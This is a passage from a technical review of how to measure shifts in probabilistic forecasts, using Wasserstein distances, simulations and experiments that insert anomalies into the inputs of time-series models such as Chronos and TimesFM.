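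The error can be far larger when an anomaly affects only the tail. Suppose the clean forecast is normal with a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, and the anomaly moves 5% of the probability up by D = 100 megawatts. W1 is 0.05D = 5 megawatts. If the probability comes from the top 5% of the forecast, none of the deciles moves. If it comes evenly from the whole forecast, the deciles rise by an average of 0.2 megawatts, and they would rise by the same amount if D were 1,000 megawatts.

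No formula can recover a forecast's tails from its deciles alone. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that estimating the 1st or 99th percentile from a model trained on the deciles is unreliable without retraining. When comparing such a model with one that returns samples, it's fairer to reduce the samples to the same nine deciles first. Otherwise the sampling model may look less stable only because its samples include the tails.

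### Hour by hour or whole paths

For a forecast of several hours, the average of the hourly W1 distances can't detect a change in how the hours depend on each other.

Suppose F and G both forecast two hours, and each hour is normal with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. The correlation between the hours is 0.9 under F and −0.9 under G. The distance between F and G is zero at each hour, but the chance that the two-hour total exceeds its mean by more than 3 megawatts is 6% under F and practically zero under G. This difference matters to someone sizing a battery.

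A joint distance treats each path as one point in a space with as many dimensions as hours. For normal distributions, Panaretos and Zemel give a formula for W2 in terms of the means and covariance matrices. In this example it simplifies, because both forecasts have the same natural axes, the sum and the difference of the two hours, each divided by √2. F has standard deviations of √1.9 and √0.1 along these axes, and G has them the other way round. So

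W2² = 2(√1.9 − √0.1)² = 2.26,

and W2 is 1.50.

del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the basis to compare multivariate distributions*, show how the two approaches are related. The sum of the hourly squared W2 distances never exceeds the joint squared W2. The two are equal exactly when the forecasts share a copula, which is the part of a joint distribution that describes how values at different hours go together, separately from the distribution at each hour. They also show that measuring along other perpendicular axes can recover more of the joint distance. In the example, the sum and difference axes recover all of it.

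Models that return only hourly quantiles have no joint forecast to compare. One can build paths by adding a copula estimated from the history, as *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) does for Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2, but the joint distance between such paths gives no information about the model beyond the hourly distances. If one estimates the copula separately from the clean and the anomalous history, part of the joint distance comes from the anomaly's effect on that estimate rather than from the model. If one uses the clean history's copula for both, the theorem of del Barrio and colleagues applies, and the joint squared W2 is the sum of the hourly ones.

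Choi and colleagues also provide evidence on which measures respond to dependence. On 14 forecasting tasks, they kept every hourly distribution fixed and changed only how they combined values into paths. With 100 paths, adding dependence between series improved the energy score, which extends CRPS to whole paths, by 0.02% and a variogram score for pairs of series by 4.7%. Adding dependence over time improved the energy score by 2.7% and a variogram score for pairs of hours by 21.6%.

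*Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines a variogram score that, for hours i and j, compares the forecast average of |Y_i − Y_j|^0.5 with the same quantity for the outcome. Comparing this average under F and G requires no outcome. The change is clear in the two-hour example, where the average is 0.55 under F and 1.15 under G.

### The cost of joint distances

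Paths have no natural order, so sorting no longer works. A computer has to pair up the two sets of n paths so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. Standard exact methods take time roughly proportional to n³, which is manageable for 100 paths but a problem for 100,000.

The number of paths needed is the bigger obstacle. In one dimension, the error of a W1 estimated from n samples shrinks as n^(−1/2). In d dimensions, *Quantified Cramér-Wold Continuity Theorem for the Kantorovich Transport Distance* (2024) gives the general rate as n^(−1/d), which can't be improved for a uniform distribution. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (2022) cites the same rate for the distance between two samples of one distribution, which is the noise floor. At this rate, halving the noise floor of a 24-hour forecast (d = 24) would take 2²⁴,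 or about 17 million, times as many paths. Real forecasts may need fewer, because hours that mostly move together behave like fewer dimensions.

With 100 paths, the floor can be about as high as the true distance for a severe failure. If the 24 hours are independent and standard normal, the nearest of 100 paths from the same forecast is on average nearly 5 away from a given path. Raising the forecast by one standard deviation in every hour gives a true distance of √24, or about 4.9.

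**Sliced distances** avoid the problem by projecting all paths onto a random direction, computing the one-dimensional distance, and averaging over many directions. The estimate for each direction converges at the faster one-dimensional rate, but most directions show only part of the change. In the two-hour example, the sliced W2 is 0.71, compared with 1.50 for the joint W2. Part of the gap comes from scale, because slicing divides the W2 of a pure shift by √d. But multiplying by √2 to correct for this gives only 1.01, so slicing also shrinks the distance more for this change in dependence than for a shift.

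**Sinkhorn distances** make the matching easier by adding a penalty, with strength λ, that favours spread-out transport plans. The spreading means that even the distance from F to itself is above zero. The usual correction, used in *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017), subtracts the self-distances:

2W_λ(F, G) − W_λ(F, F) − W_λ(G, G).

As λ approaches zero, this becomes twice the ordinary transport cost. As λ grows, it becomes an energy distance, which responds only weakly to dependence.

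A Sinkhorn estimate converges at the rate n^(−1/2) in any dimension, but *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn divergences* (2018) finds that the constant multiplying this rate depends on 1/λ. *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) gives an error bound proportional to 1 + λ^(−d/2) for even d. With 24 hours (d = 24), halving an already small λ multiplies this bound by about 4,000. So a λ small enough to approximate the Wasserstein distance well can again require enormous samples.

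For most studies of anomalies, it seems better to compute W1 separately for a few quantities that matter to the user, such as the day's total, the peak, or the largest hourly rise. Each path gives one value of each quantity, so sorting works again and the result has a clear meaning. In the two-hour example, W1 between the distributions of the total is 1.20 megawatts.

### Normalizing and averaging

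A W1 of 6 megawatts is small for a national grid but enormous for a village, so studies that combine several series usually divide each W1 by a scale factor first. The choice of scale factor can change which forecaster looks better.

Suppose two forecasters, P and Q, each receive two histories containing a false spike, one from a large substation and one from a small feeder line. P returns 1,000 draws and Q returns 100.

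| | Substation | Feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of past demand (MW) | 10 | 0.5 |
| Size of the spike (MW) | 100 | 50 |
| W1 for P (MW) | 6 | 0.1 |
| W1 for Q (MW) | 3 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation of P's clean forecast (MW) | 4 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of Q's clean forecast (MW) | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Dividing each W1 and then averaging over the two series gives:

| Divide W1 by | P | Q | Smaller shift |
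|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MW) | 3.05 | 1.70 | Q |
| Standard deviation of past demand | 0.40 | 0.55 | P |
| Size of the spike | 0.031 | 0.019 | Q |
| Standard deviation of the clean forecast | 1.00 | 1.80 | P |
| Noise floor | 17 | 10 | Q |

Without normalization, the substation dominates the average. Dividing each W1 by the standard deviation of past demand gives the feeder a fair weight, but the standard deviation has to come from the clean history. If 100 readings have a mean of 50 megawatts and a standard deviation of 5, changing one typical reading to 400 raises the standard deviation to 35, which would make the same W1 look a seventh as large.

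Dividing the shift by the size of the spike gives the shift per megawatt of input error. This ratio is useful for comparing small faults, but it makes a forecaster look too good on huge spikes, which should be easier to recognise as false. It also has no obvious meaning for a missing block.

Dividing the shift by the clean forecast's spread expresses it relative to the forecaster's own uncertainty. This penalises sharp forecasts, so a vague forecaster can look stable. Dividing by the altered forecast's spread would be worse, because a forecaster could then lower its score by becoming less certain after the anomaly.

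The ratio to the noise floor shows how clearly the shift stands out from chance. It grows with the number of draws, so it shouldn't be used to rank forecasters. In the example, P has the higher ratio only because it returned ten times as many draws as Q.

Dividing each series' W1 by its past demand seems the best default for combining series, with the raw W1 reported alongside. The order of averaging also affects the combined result. Choi and colleagues average within each dataset before averaging across datasets, so a dataset with three test cases counts as much as one with 32. Pooling all the cases would give the larger dataset more than ten times the weight.

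### What another team needs to know

Small conventions affect the result enough that a study has to state them. *FaCoDiff* (2026), a paper on forecasting several related series, is a good model for this. It specifies how it interpolates percentiles, which norm it uses for joint scores, and that its pair averages include each draw's zero distance to itself. For a forecast shift, another team would need:

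- the distance and its order, and for W2 whether the figure is the root or the square
- the number of draws, and whether F and G used the same random numbers
- for quantile output, the levels, their weights and the treatment of the tails
- the noise floor and how the team estimated it
- whether the distance is hourly or joint, and where any joint paths came from
- the number of directions for a sliced distance, or λ and the cost function for a Sinkhorn distance
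- the normalizer, the data used to compute it, and the order of averaging over hours, series and anomalies

Publishing the draws or quantiles themselves is even better, because readers can then compute other distances. Most of the list fits into a sentence or two. For P at the substation, these could read: "W1 for the next hour was 6.0 megawatts, computed from 1,000 independent draws per forecast, without normalization. The average W1 between 200 pairs of clean runs was 0.23 megawatts."

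## Simulations in which the right forecast is known

Unlike recorded data, a simulator can generate the future that follows from an inserted event. It also provides the correct forecast distribution, P, so one can measure how far F and G each are from P.

Suppose that each hour, demand's deviation from its average is 0.8 times the previous hour's deviation, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. Demand is exactly average, but the meter shows a jump of 10 megawatts. Without the jump, the forecast for the next hour's deviation is F = N(0, 1). A forecaster that treats the jump as real gives G = N(8, 1), so W1 between F and G is 8 megawatts.

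| Cause of the jump | Correct forecast P | W1 from F to P | W1 from G to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reading | N(0, 1) | 0 | 8 |
| Real surge | N(8, 1) | 8 | 0 |
| Unknown, both equally likely | Half of each | 4 | 4 |

The forecast shift is the same in every row, but it is harmful in the first row and justified in the second. Time series researchers call the false reading an additive outlier and the real surge an innovation outlier. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces this distinction to work by Fox in 1972.

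The third row is the fairest standard for a forecaster that sees only the history. If the simulator produces false and real jumps equally often, the best forecast has two peaks, and issuing either F or G instead of that forecast raises the expected CRPS by 1.72 megawatts.

*Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012) simulated both kinds of outlier for the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy readings. The classical filter followed real shocks only after a delay, and additive outliers distorted its estimates. One robust version ignored the additive outliers, and a different one followed the real shocks almost immediately. *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) uses KL divergence to compare the filter's estimates with and without a contaminated reading. As the contamination grows,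 this divergence increases without limit for the standard filter but stays bounded for the robust one. The bound is desirable if the reading is false, but it could also stop the filter from following a real reading, and a comparison without P wouldn't reveal this.

An old outlier can also do harm if the operator refits the model afterwards. Ledolter (1989), in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, found that point forecasts hardly change unless the outlier is close to the start of the forecast. Prediction intervals, however, are quite sensitive, because the outlier inflates the estimated noise. In the example above, one false jump of 10 megawatts among 100 readings would raise the estimated standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 1.6 megawatts, even if the jump was 50 hours ago. The true distribution hasn't widened, so the resulting W1 of about 0.5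 megawatts is all harmful.

*Generative and Nonparametric Approaches for Conditional Distribution Estimation* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance to the true distribution as the main measure in its simulations. Forecasting benchmarks more often compare forecasts with the true signal. In *SynTSBench*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) added noise to a known signal, with ten times the signal's variance, and scored point forecasts against both the noisy observations and the signal. Two neural networks, TimesNet and PatchTST, had similar mean squared errors against the observations (1.03 for TimesNet and 1.09 for PatchTST). Against the signal, PatchTST's error was more than three times as large as TimesNet's (0.082 compared with 0.025).

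Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, simulated an anomaly that changes the future too. They generated pairs of monthly series, one with a lasting level shift and one without, and used separate random numbers for the shift so that the two series were identical until it occurred. A method that repeats last year's values got worse only if the shift came within the last year. A neural network that takes 18 months of data as input was strongly affected by shifts within that window and barely affected by earlier ones. Automatic exponential smoothing, which fits the whole history, lost a little accuracy with older shifts but did far better than the others when the shift came six months back. Sprangers and colleagues measured only errors, but the same pairs could also be used to compare F, G and P.

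### Two forecasters with equal errors and different profits

*Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, by Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, simulates two forecasters with nearly equal CRPS to study forecast revisions. Each comparison is between two distributions from the same forecaster at different times, and none of the inputs are anomalous.

A supplier sells a perishable product. Demand in each period is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around a mean μ, which varies around 20. The supplier receives a forecast three periods ahead, then updates two periods and one period ahead. Each forecast is biased, and the bias halves with every update. The bias stays in the same direction for the "stable" forecaster and switches direction at each update for the "unstable" one.

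The paper's formula and CRPS values correspond to averaging a draw from the true distribution with a draw from a biased one, although the paper calls the forecasts mixtures. Averaging gives normal forecasts whose means are off by 4, 2 and 1 units, so their W1 distance from the truth can be calculated. The table shows the half of the periods in which the first forecast is too high. In the other half, all the signs are reversed.

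| Periods ahead | Error of mean, stable | Error of mean, unstable | CRPS, stable / unstable | W1 from truth, both | W1 from previous forecast, stable / unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +4 | +4 | 2.91 / 2.91 | 4.00 | – |
| 2 | +2 | −2 | 1.43 / 1.44 | 2.00 | 2.00 / 6.00 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 3.00 |

The CRPS values, averaged over 10,000 periods, are practically equal because being 2 units too low is, on average, as bad as being 2 units too high. W1 between successive forecasts depends on whether they err on the same side of the truth. If one forecast is 4 units from the truth and the next is 2 units from it, the distance between them can be anything from 2 to 6 units, and the two forecasters are at opposite ends of that range.

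The supplier can order at each of the three times. Early units cost between 1 and 2, and later ones cost more. The penalty for cancelling also rises with time, and unsold units are worthless. Van Belle and colleagues tried three strategies. In the "myopic" strategy, the supplier adjusts the order each time to the quantile that maximises expected profit. In "anticipation", the supplier orders the median at the first two opportunities and the profit-maximising quantile at the last. In "procrastination", the supplier buys everything at the end.

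| Price and strategy | Profit, unstable | Profit, stable | Gain | Periods in which stable earned more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, myopic | 162.46 | 163.81 | 0.83% | 81% |
| 10, anticipation | 162.40 | 164.41 | 1.24% | 77% |
| 10, procrastination | 150.67 | 150.67 | 0% | 50% |
| 5, myopic | 63.61 | 64.96 | 2.12% | 80% |
| 5, anticipation | 63.21 | 65.39 | 3.49% | 76% |
| 5, procrastination | 52.26 | 52.26 | 0% | 50% |

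An example using the anticipation strategy shows how unstable forecasts reduce profit. The price is 10, the true mean is 20, and all costs are in the middle of their ranges. If the first forecast is too high, the supplier with the unstable forecaster orders 24 units, cancels 6 when the median falls to 18, and then buys back almost 4 at one and a half times the original cost. With the stable forecaster, the supplier cancels only 2. The expected profit is about 160.8 with the unstable forecaster and 165.7 with the stable one.

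If the first forecast is too low, the supplier earns slightly more with the unstable forecaster, about 164.0 against 163.0, because the forecaster's overshoot leads the supplier to buy useful stock before the last price rise. The average of the two cases agrees with the reported profits to within 0.1. So a large revision doesn't always reduce profit, and its effect depends on whether it makes the supplier undo an earlier decision.

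Procrastination removes the difference between the forecasters because it uses only their last forecasts, which are equally good. But it costs the supplier about 12 units of profit at the higher price, far more than the 2 or less lost to instability.

A false reading that enters the history before one order and is corrected before the next could cause the same cancelling and rebuying, though this is inferred from the simulation and wasn't tested in it.

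Van Belle and colleagues then tested revisions on real data, using 48,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition and daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products from its successor, M5. They trained a neural network on a weighted sum of CRPS and the W1 between forecasts of the same period made one step apart. Allowing CRPS to rise by 1% reduced that W1 by about 30% on M4 and 65% on M5, and allowing it to rise by 10% reduced W1 by 69% and 92%. Further gains in stability therefore required a much larger loss of accuracy.

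The most stable forecasts were less accurate. Never updating the first forecast reduces W1 to zero, but it raised CRPS by 29% on M4 and 4% on M5. A method that repeats last year's values was also almost perfectly stable on M4, but its CRPS was more than twice the network's. These tests show how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are kept stable, but they can't show which revisions were justified, because P is unknown in real data.

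### Known noise in known systems

In *Noise Titration*, Wang (2026) generated series from known equations and added normally distributed noise with a known standard deviation σ. Some of the systems are chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state soon lead to very different paths. If the equations are deterministic and the current state is known exactly, the correct forecast is a normal distribution centred on the true path, with standard deviation σ. Raising σ step by step shows the noise level at which a forecaster begins to fail.

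Wang's own model, Fern, outputs a joint normal distribution over future steps. Since the true distribution is also normal, the closed formula gives the W2 between them without sampling noise. Wang presents this as an advantage of the method but reports no W2 values, so the evidence consists of squared errors, CRPS and calibration tests.

The comparison includes Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.5, each given 336 past steps. Wang trained Fern on these systems but used the other models without further training. The table gives the CRPS over 64 steps before any noise is added.

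| System | Fern | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 | Chronos-Bolt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz (chaotic) | 0.555 | 3.88 | 4.31 | 4.82 |
| Rössler (chaotic) | 0.090 | 0.206 | 0.230 | 0.559 |
| Chua circuit (chaotic) | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.082 |
| Double well (random) | 0.135 | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.132 |

Fern performs far better than the other models on the Lorenz system, but TimesFM is best on the Chua circuit. Results are nearly tied on the double well, in which a value moves randomly around two stable levels. Wang attributes the foundation models' failures to "context parroting", meaning that they continue the series by copying similar stretches of the history. That may be right, but Fern's training on the same systems could also explain much of the gap.

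Wang added noise for Fern and the Chronos models only. Here the known truth allows a calculation that the paper doesn't make. On a deterministic system, a perfect forecast has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, and anything above that is the average Cramér distance between the forecast and the truth. For the Rössler system over 192 steps, the CRPS and, in brackets, the excess over a perfect forecast are:

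| σ | Fern | Chronos-2 | Chronos-Bolt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 (0.06) | 1.09 (1.09) | 2.38 (2.38) |
| 0.25 | 0.35 (0.21) | 1.31 (1.17) | 2.10 (1.96) |
| 1 | 0.84 (0.27) | 1.81 (1.25) | 2.58 (2.02) |
| 2 | 1.58 (0.46) | 2.37 (1.25) | 3.11 (1.98) |

Chronos-2's CRPS more than doubles, but nearly all of the increase comes from noise that no forecast could predict. Its excess grows only from 1.09 to 1.25, though its forecasts at this horizon were already so inaccurate that they couldn't get much worse. Fern's excess grows more, from 0.06 to 0.46, but is still the smallest. Some of the excess may also be unavoidable, because a forecaster that sees noisy readings can't know the exact current state, and chaos magnifies that uncertainty. On the double well, Chronos-2 had a lower CRPS than Fern at every noise level.

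Chronos-Bolt's mean squared error on the Rössler system fell from 107.7 without noise to 44.3 at σ = 0.25. The forecasts must have moved closer to the true path when the history became noisy. Wang suggests instead that noise in the outcomes accidentally brought them closer to the forecasts, but independent noise in the outcomes raises the expected squared error by σ², whatever the forecast is. This large, beneficial forecast shift may not be typical, because it comes from a single simulated path with a single draw of the noise.

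The calibration tests cover only Fern. On the double well, Fern's 50% intervals contained 52% of outcomes at σ = 0.25, but only 27% at σ = 1 and 14% at σ = 2. But its errors passed a test of normality more often as the noise increased, from 66% of forecast steps at σ = 0.25 to 94% at σ = 2. Taken alone, this test would make the forecasts appear to improve, because it checks only the shape of the error distribution, and at σ = 2 the errors were mostly the normally distributed noise Wang had added.

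Neither part of the study tests a sudden anomaly. Noise on every reading resembles the output of a poor meter more than a spike. Wang also ran versions in which the equations change partway through, but the change comes after 35% of the series and the test data are the last 10%. The 336 steps given to each model in testing therefore never include the change.

### What a simulator leaves out

A simulation gives the correct forecast only for the process its designer chose. In the demand example, F and G were equally far from the correct forecast because false and real jumps were equally common. If 90% of the jumps were false, the W1 distance from the correct forecast would be 0.8 megawatts for a forecast that ignored them and 7.2 megawatts for one that followed them. If 90% were real, these distances would be swapped. The designer's assumption about the share of false jumps therefore determines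 which forecaster looks better, and only records from real meters can show the actual share.

Simulated series can also lack basic features of real ones, such as a daily cycle. Sprangers and colleagues pretrained models on simulated hourly series, and the models forecast real series badly. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly regular daily cycle, the typical simulated series scored 0.03 and the typical real one 0.92. Adding daily and weekly cycles to the simulated series reduced the models' errors by 43 to 63%. The researchers found the omission because they had real series to compare with, which a purely simulated test of anomalies would not have.

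Foundation models add a further difficulty because many were trained partly on synthetic series. Chronos's training data included curves drawn from Gaussian processes, and TimesFM's included simulated trends, seasonal patterns and steps. A simulated test may resemble one model's training data more than another's, so a good score could reflect this resemblance rather than an ability to handle real faults.

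## Experiments that insert anomalies into the input of trained models

A simulator provides the correct forecast only for an invented process. To test a trained model on real series, researchers usually insert the anomaly themselves. They forecast once from the recorded history and once from a copy with an altered value, for example one reading raised to 400 megawatts, and score both forecasts against the same recorded outcome. The model, the series and the target stay the same, so apart from sampling noise, any difference comes from the anomaly.

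Other teams can repeat such a test only if they know the type, size, position and number of the anomalies. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (2025) is a good example of such reporting, although it uses simulated data. Each outlier is 5 units in size, and a test stretch of 20 readings contains zero to four outliers at fixed positions, such as the 5th and 15th readings. The fixed spacing prevents adjacent outliers. The study computes errors against the values before the outliers were added.

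A spike in the last hour can affect a forecast far more than one from a week ago, so random placement averages over very different tests. In the TS-Fault benchmark, Zhao and colleagues look for the stretch of history that matters most to the forecast. For one of their four criteria, they hide a stretch from a reference model, forecast again, and add up the squared differences between the two point forecasts over the horizon. For single-number forecasts, each squared difference is a squared W2 distance, so this criterion measures forecast shift. But they use it only to decide where to put the fault, and they report the results as errors.

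Insertion studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly report only forecast errors. The closest uses of Wasserstein distances don't involve inserted anomalies. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* compares successive forecasts of the same period, and *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026), a paper on safety stocks, cites earlier work that measured disagreement between density forecasts. Adding the 1-Wasserstein distance (W1) to an insertion study would take little extra work, because the researchers already have the forecasts made with and without the anomaly.

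### Outliers in a sine wave

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, by Yu, Maddix and colleagues, explains why Chronos and Chronos-Bolt react differently to outliers. Both have the same kind of backbone and similar training data, but they encode their input differently. Chronos sorts values into a fixed set of bins and learns a separate vector for each bin. Chronos-Bolt groups 16 consecutive values into a patch and passes the patch through a small network, so its encoding is continuous. Yu and colleagues also trained a Chronos-Bolt with single-value patches to separate the effect of the patches from that of the encoding.

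One study added outliers to a sine wave, first increasing the size of a fixed number of outliers and then increasing their number. It repeated each test 30 times and measured the mean squared error.

The size of the outliers mattered because of how the models encode values. A continuous encoding, like the one in Chronos-Bolt, turns large values into large vectors, so a large outlier dominates the encoded history and the forecast gets worse as the outlier grows. In Chronos, the vector for an extreme bin needn't be larger than the others, which makes outliers less extreme in the input to the rest of the network. Chronos was therefore more accurate than Chronos-Bolt as long as the outliers were few and fairly small.

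The more accurate patch size depended on the number of outliers, so a test at only one level of contamination could have favoured either design. Without outliers, the Chronos-Bolt with single-value patches was more accurate than the one with patches of 16 values. With many outliers, the larger patches worked better because they favour slow patterns over fast ones, and scattered outliers are a fast pattern.

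Chronos sometimes predicts a new outlier because it is trained to give a probability to each bin, so it can put probability on two separate values and none on the values between them. When the history jumped at random between 0 and 1, Chronos gave almost all its probability to those two values, while the point forecasts of Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM moved towards the middle.

After a history full of outliers, it may be reasonable to forecast a small probability of another one. Squared error can't show whether Chronos did this or shifted its whole forecast, but comparing W1 with and without trimming could.

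### Missing readings

In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) tested their model t0-alpha together with Chronos-2 and TiRex on 12 forecasting tasks. They hid between 10% and 75% of each history, either at scattered points or in contiguous blocks that imitate sensor outages, and gave all three models the same gaps. The table gives the geometric mean of relative CRPS across the tasks.

| Gaps | Model | 10% hidden | 25% | 50% | 75% |
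|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | t0-alpha | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| Scattered | Chronos-2 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Scattered | TiRex | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Blocks | t0-alpha | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| Blocks | Chronos-2 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Blocks | TiRex | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

Scattered gaps did more damage than blocks in every comparison, which surprised Meyer and colleagues. They attribute this to t0-alpha reading its history in patches of 32 values. If each value has a 10% chance of being missing, only about 3% of patches are complete. When the same number of missing values is grouped in blocks, most patches are untouched.

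Chronos-2 lost the least accuracy in every setting except the one with 10% of values missing in blocks, where TiRex lost slightly less. Part of this advantage comes from the test procedure, because Chronos-2 forecast the series in each dataset together and could use information from one series to fill gaps in another.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. On a series of COVID-19 deaths, hiding 75% of the points at random multiplied the CRPS by 6.5 for t0-alpha, 5.7 for TiRex and 4.4 for Chronos-2. Forecasts of high-frequency operational data barely worsened. In a separate test on the COVID-19 series, t0-alpha's CRPS was 22% lower when it received only the last 64 points than when it received all 182, probably because the early pandemic was a poor guide to what followed.

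A forecast should widen when the forecaster has less information, but relative CRPS doesn't show whether it did. An increase of 31% could mean that the forecast widened appropriately or that it moved to the wrong place. Splitting W1 into shift and dispersion would distinguish these cases, although t0-alpha returns only five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, so the result would exclude the tails.

### Smoothing suspicious stretches

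*GITCO* (Pandey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) smooths the part of an ordinary history that seems most likely to harm the forecast, rather than inserting an anomaly. The main test uses TimesFM 2.5, which reads 512 values in 16 patches. A small classifier first determines whether to intervene, based on general features of the series such as the strength of its seasonal pattern. If so, one of three small networks, chosen to suit the series, selects the most disruptive patch, and a five-point moving average smooths it.

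Pandey and colleagues measure errors with MASE, which divides a point forecast's mean absolute error by that of a simple seasonal forecast on past data. The method intervened in 24 of 53 datasets and reduced the total MASE by 1.03. They give the average reduction as 1.95% over all datasets and 4.30% over the 24. These figures match 1.03 divided by 53 and by 24, so they appear to be average reductions in hundredths of a unit of MASE, not percentages. The percentage reductions that Pandey and colleagues report for individual datasets add up to 57.33, which would make the averages 1.1% and 2.4%.

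Choosing the network contributed more to the gain than using the classifier to decide whether to intervene. Smoothing one patch in every dataset, without either step, helped in only 36% of them, so a patch that looks anomalous is evidently often informative. The percentage reductions added up to 4.41 without either step, 24.83 with the classifier alone, 42.16 with the choice of network alone, and 57.33 with both. For Chronos-2, smoothing could have helped in 12 to 24 of the datasets, but no rule based on the same features predicted which ones.

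W1 between the forecasts with and without smoothing would measure how much a forecast depends on the suspicious patch, and it could be computed before any outcome is available. It might be a useful extra feature for the classifier, particularly for Chronos-2, but it couldn't replace the classifier because a forecast can also depend heavily on a correct patch.

### Training a model to ignore some anomalies and follow others

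One way to teach a forecaster to ignore false readings but follow real surges is to add artificial anomalies to its training data.

*Weighted Contrastive Learning for Anomaly-Aware Time-Series Forecasting* (Ekstrand, Mattsson and colleagues, 2025) inserts anomalies into daily withdrawals from about 1,300 cash machines, recorded over two years. The anomalies imitate demand during a past crisis. Each starts near the end of the history and continues into the forecast period, so a good forecast has to follow it. The table gives the symmetric percentage error of 14-day forecasts, with the standard deviation over five runs.

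| Training | Normal data | Anomalous data |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data only | 28.73 | 37.91 |
| Fine-tuning on anomalies | 31.50 ± 0.87 | 30.69 ± 2.03 |
| Contrastive, unweighted | 28.62 ± 0.97 | 33.09 ± 0.96 |
| Contrastive, weighted (WECA) | 28.70 ± 1.00 | 31.78 ± 1.93 |

Fine-tuning made forecasts much better during anomalies but worse on normal days. Contrastive training avoided the decline on normal days. It trains the network to represent an altered history similarly to the original, and the weighted version, WECA, enforces this similarity less strongly when the alteration is severe. The benefit of the weighting itself is doubtful. WECA's advantage over unweighted training is 1.3 points, smaller than its standard deviation, and in a separate comparison the unweighted method scored 31.82, practically the same as WECA. The test contains no false surges, so a model that followed every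 surge would do well in it.

Co-TSFA, the later method of Ekstrand and colleagues, trains on altered copies with both kinds of anomaly. Input-only anomalies start in the first half of the history, and input-output anomalies start in the last 5 to 15%. Training measures how similar the model's internal representation of each copy is to that of the original, and how similar their futures are. It penalises the difference between these two similarities, so the representation should change only when the future does.

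The effect on cash demand was modest. These are mean absolute errors without and with Co-TSFA for four of the six networks tested:

| Network | Clean | Input-only | Input-output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 0.232 → 0.231 | 0.276 → 0.268 | 0.369 → 0.357 |
| iTransformer | 0.237 → 0.238 | 0.253 → 0.251 | 0.359 → 0.333 |
| PAttn | 0.255 → 0.258 | 0.269 → 0.274 | 0.341 → 0.324 |
| Informer | 0.275 → 0.270 | 0.276 → 0.276 | 0.301 → 0.301 |

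On traffic data with input-output anomalies, Co-TSFA had a much lower error than RobustTSF, an earlier method (0.206 against 0.865). But Co-TSFA had been trained on anomalies of the same shape, while RobustTSF is designed for isolated outliers. When isolated Gaussian spikes affected 10% of readings, RobustTSF had the lower error (0.424 against 0.512).

A more serious problem is that an anomaly's position reveals its type. In training, early anomalies never affect the future and late ones always do, and the tests appear to use the same placement. A model could therefore succeed by ignoring old anomalies and following recent ones. That rule would fail at the substation, where the false reading is only three hours old. A better test would put both types at the same positions and give the model some other clue, such as a second meter.

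Measuring the forecast shift would be especially informative here, because the researchers add the anomaly to the future themselves and know exactly how far the forecast should shift. Dividing the forecast shift by the true change in the future would give 1 for a full response. For input-only anomalies, the shift should be zero. The mean absolute error combines the missing response with the forecast's ordinary error, so it isn't clear how much of TimesNet's 0.357 comes from each.

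### Scenarios instead of noise

In their position paper on stress testing, Zhao and colleagues argue that random noise and random gaps can't represent the failures that matter in practice. They point out that noise has no onset or decay and doesn't break the relations between series. Real gaps often coincide with real changes, as when a power grid enters an emergency and its monitoring starts dropping readings. Faults also spread, so one bad sensor affects equipment downstream. They add that when a model does badly on a randomly corrupted series, the error alone doesn't show what caused the failure.

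They propose building each test from a scenario. An explicit function φ(X; Θ) turns a clean history X into a stressed one, and the researchers publish the scenario parameters Θ with every test case. These parameters have to meet four requirements:

- An expert in the field can recognise each one, such as the duration of an event or the failure rate of a sensor.
- They can be combined, for example to make a demand surge coincide with a sensor outage.
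- They describe a mechanism, including what triggers a change and how it spreads, and not only how often it happens.
- Changing them raises or lowers the difficulty in a predictable way.

A benchmark should include both short events and lasting changes, each affecting either one series or several. It should report results separately by type and difficulty. Zhao and colleagues also suggest checking whether a forecaster's uncertainty grows with scenario difficulty. The dispersion component of W1 would be a natural measure of that uncertainty.

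Zhao and colleagues answer three objections. One is that some people expect larger models to cope because they will have seen enough storms and lockdowns in training. Zhao and colleagues reply that the next failure will differ from past ones, and that a new fault tests a model fairly even if it saw the clean series in training. This reply is only partly convincing, because if the target is still the recorded future, a model that has memorised the series might recover the right answer despite the fault and be mistaken for a robust one.

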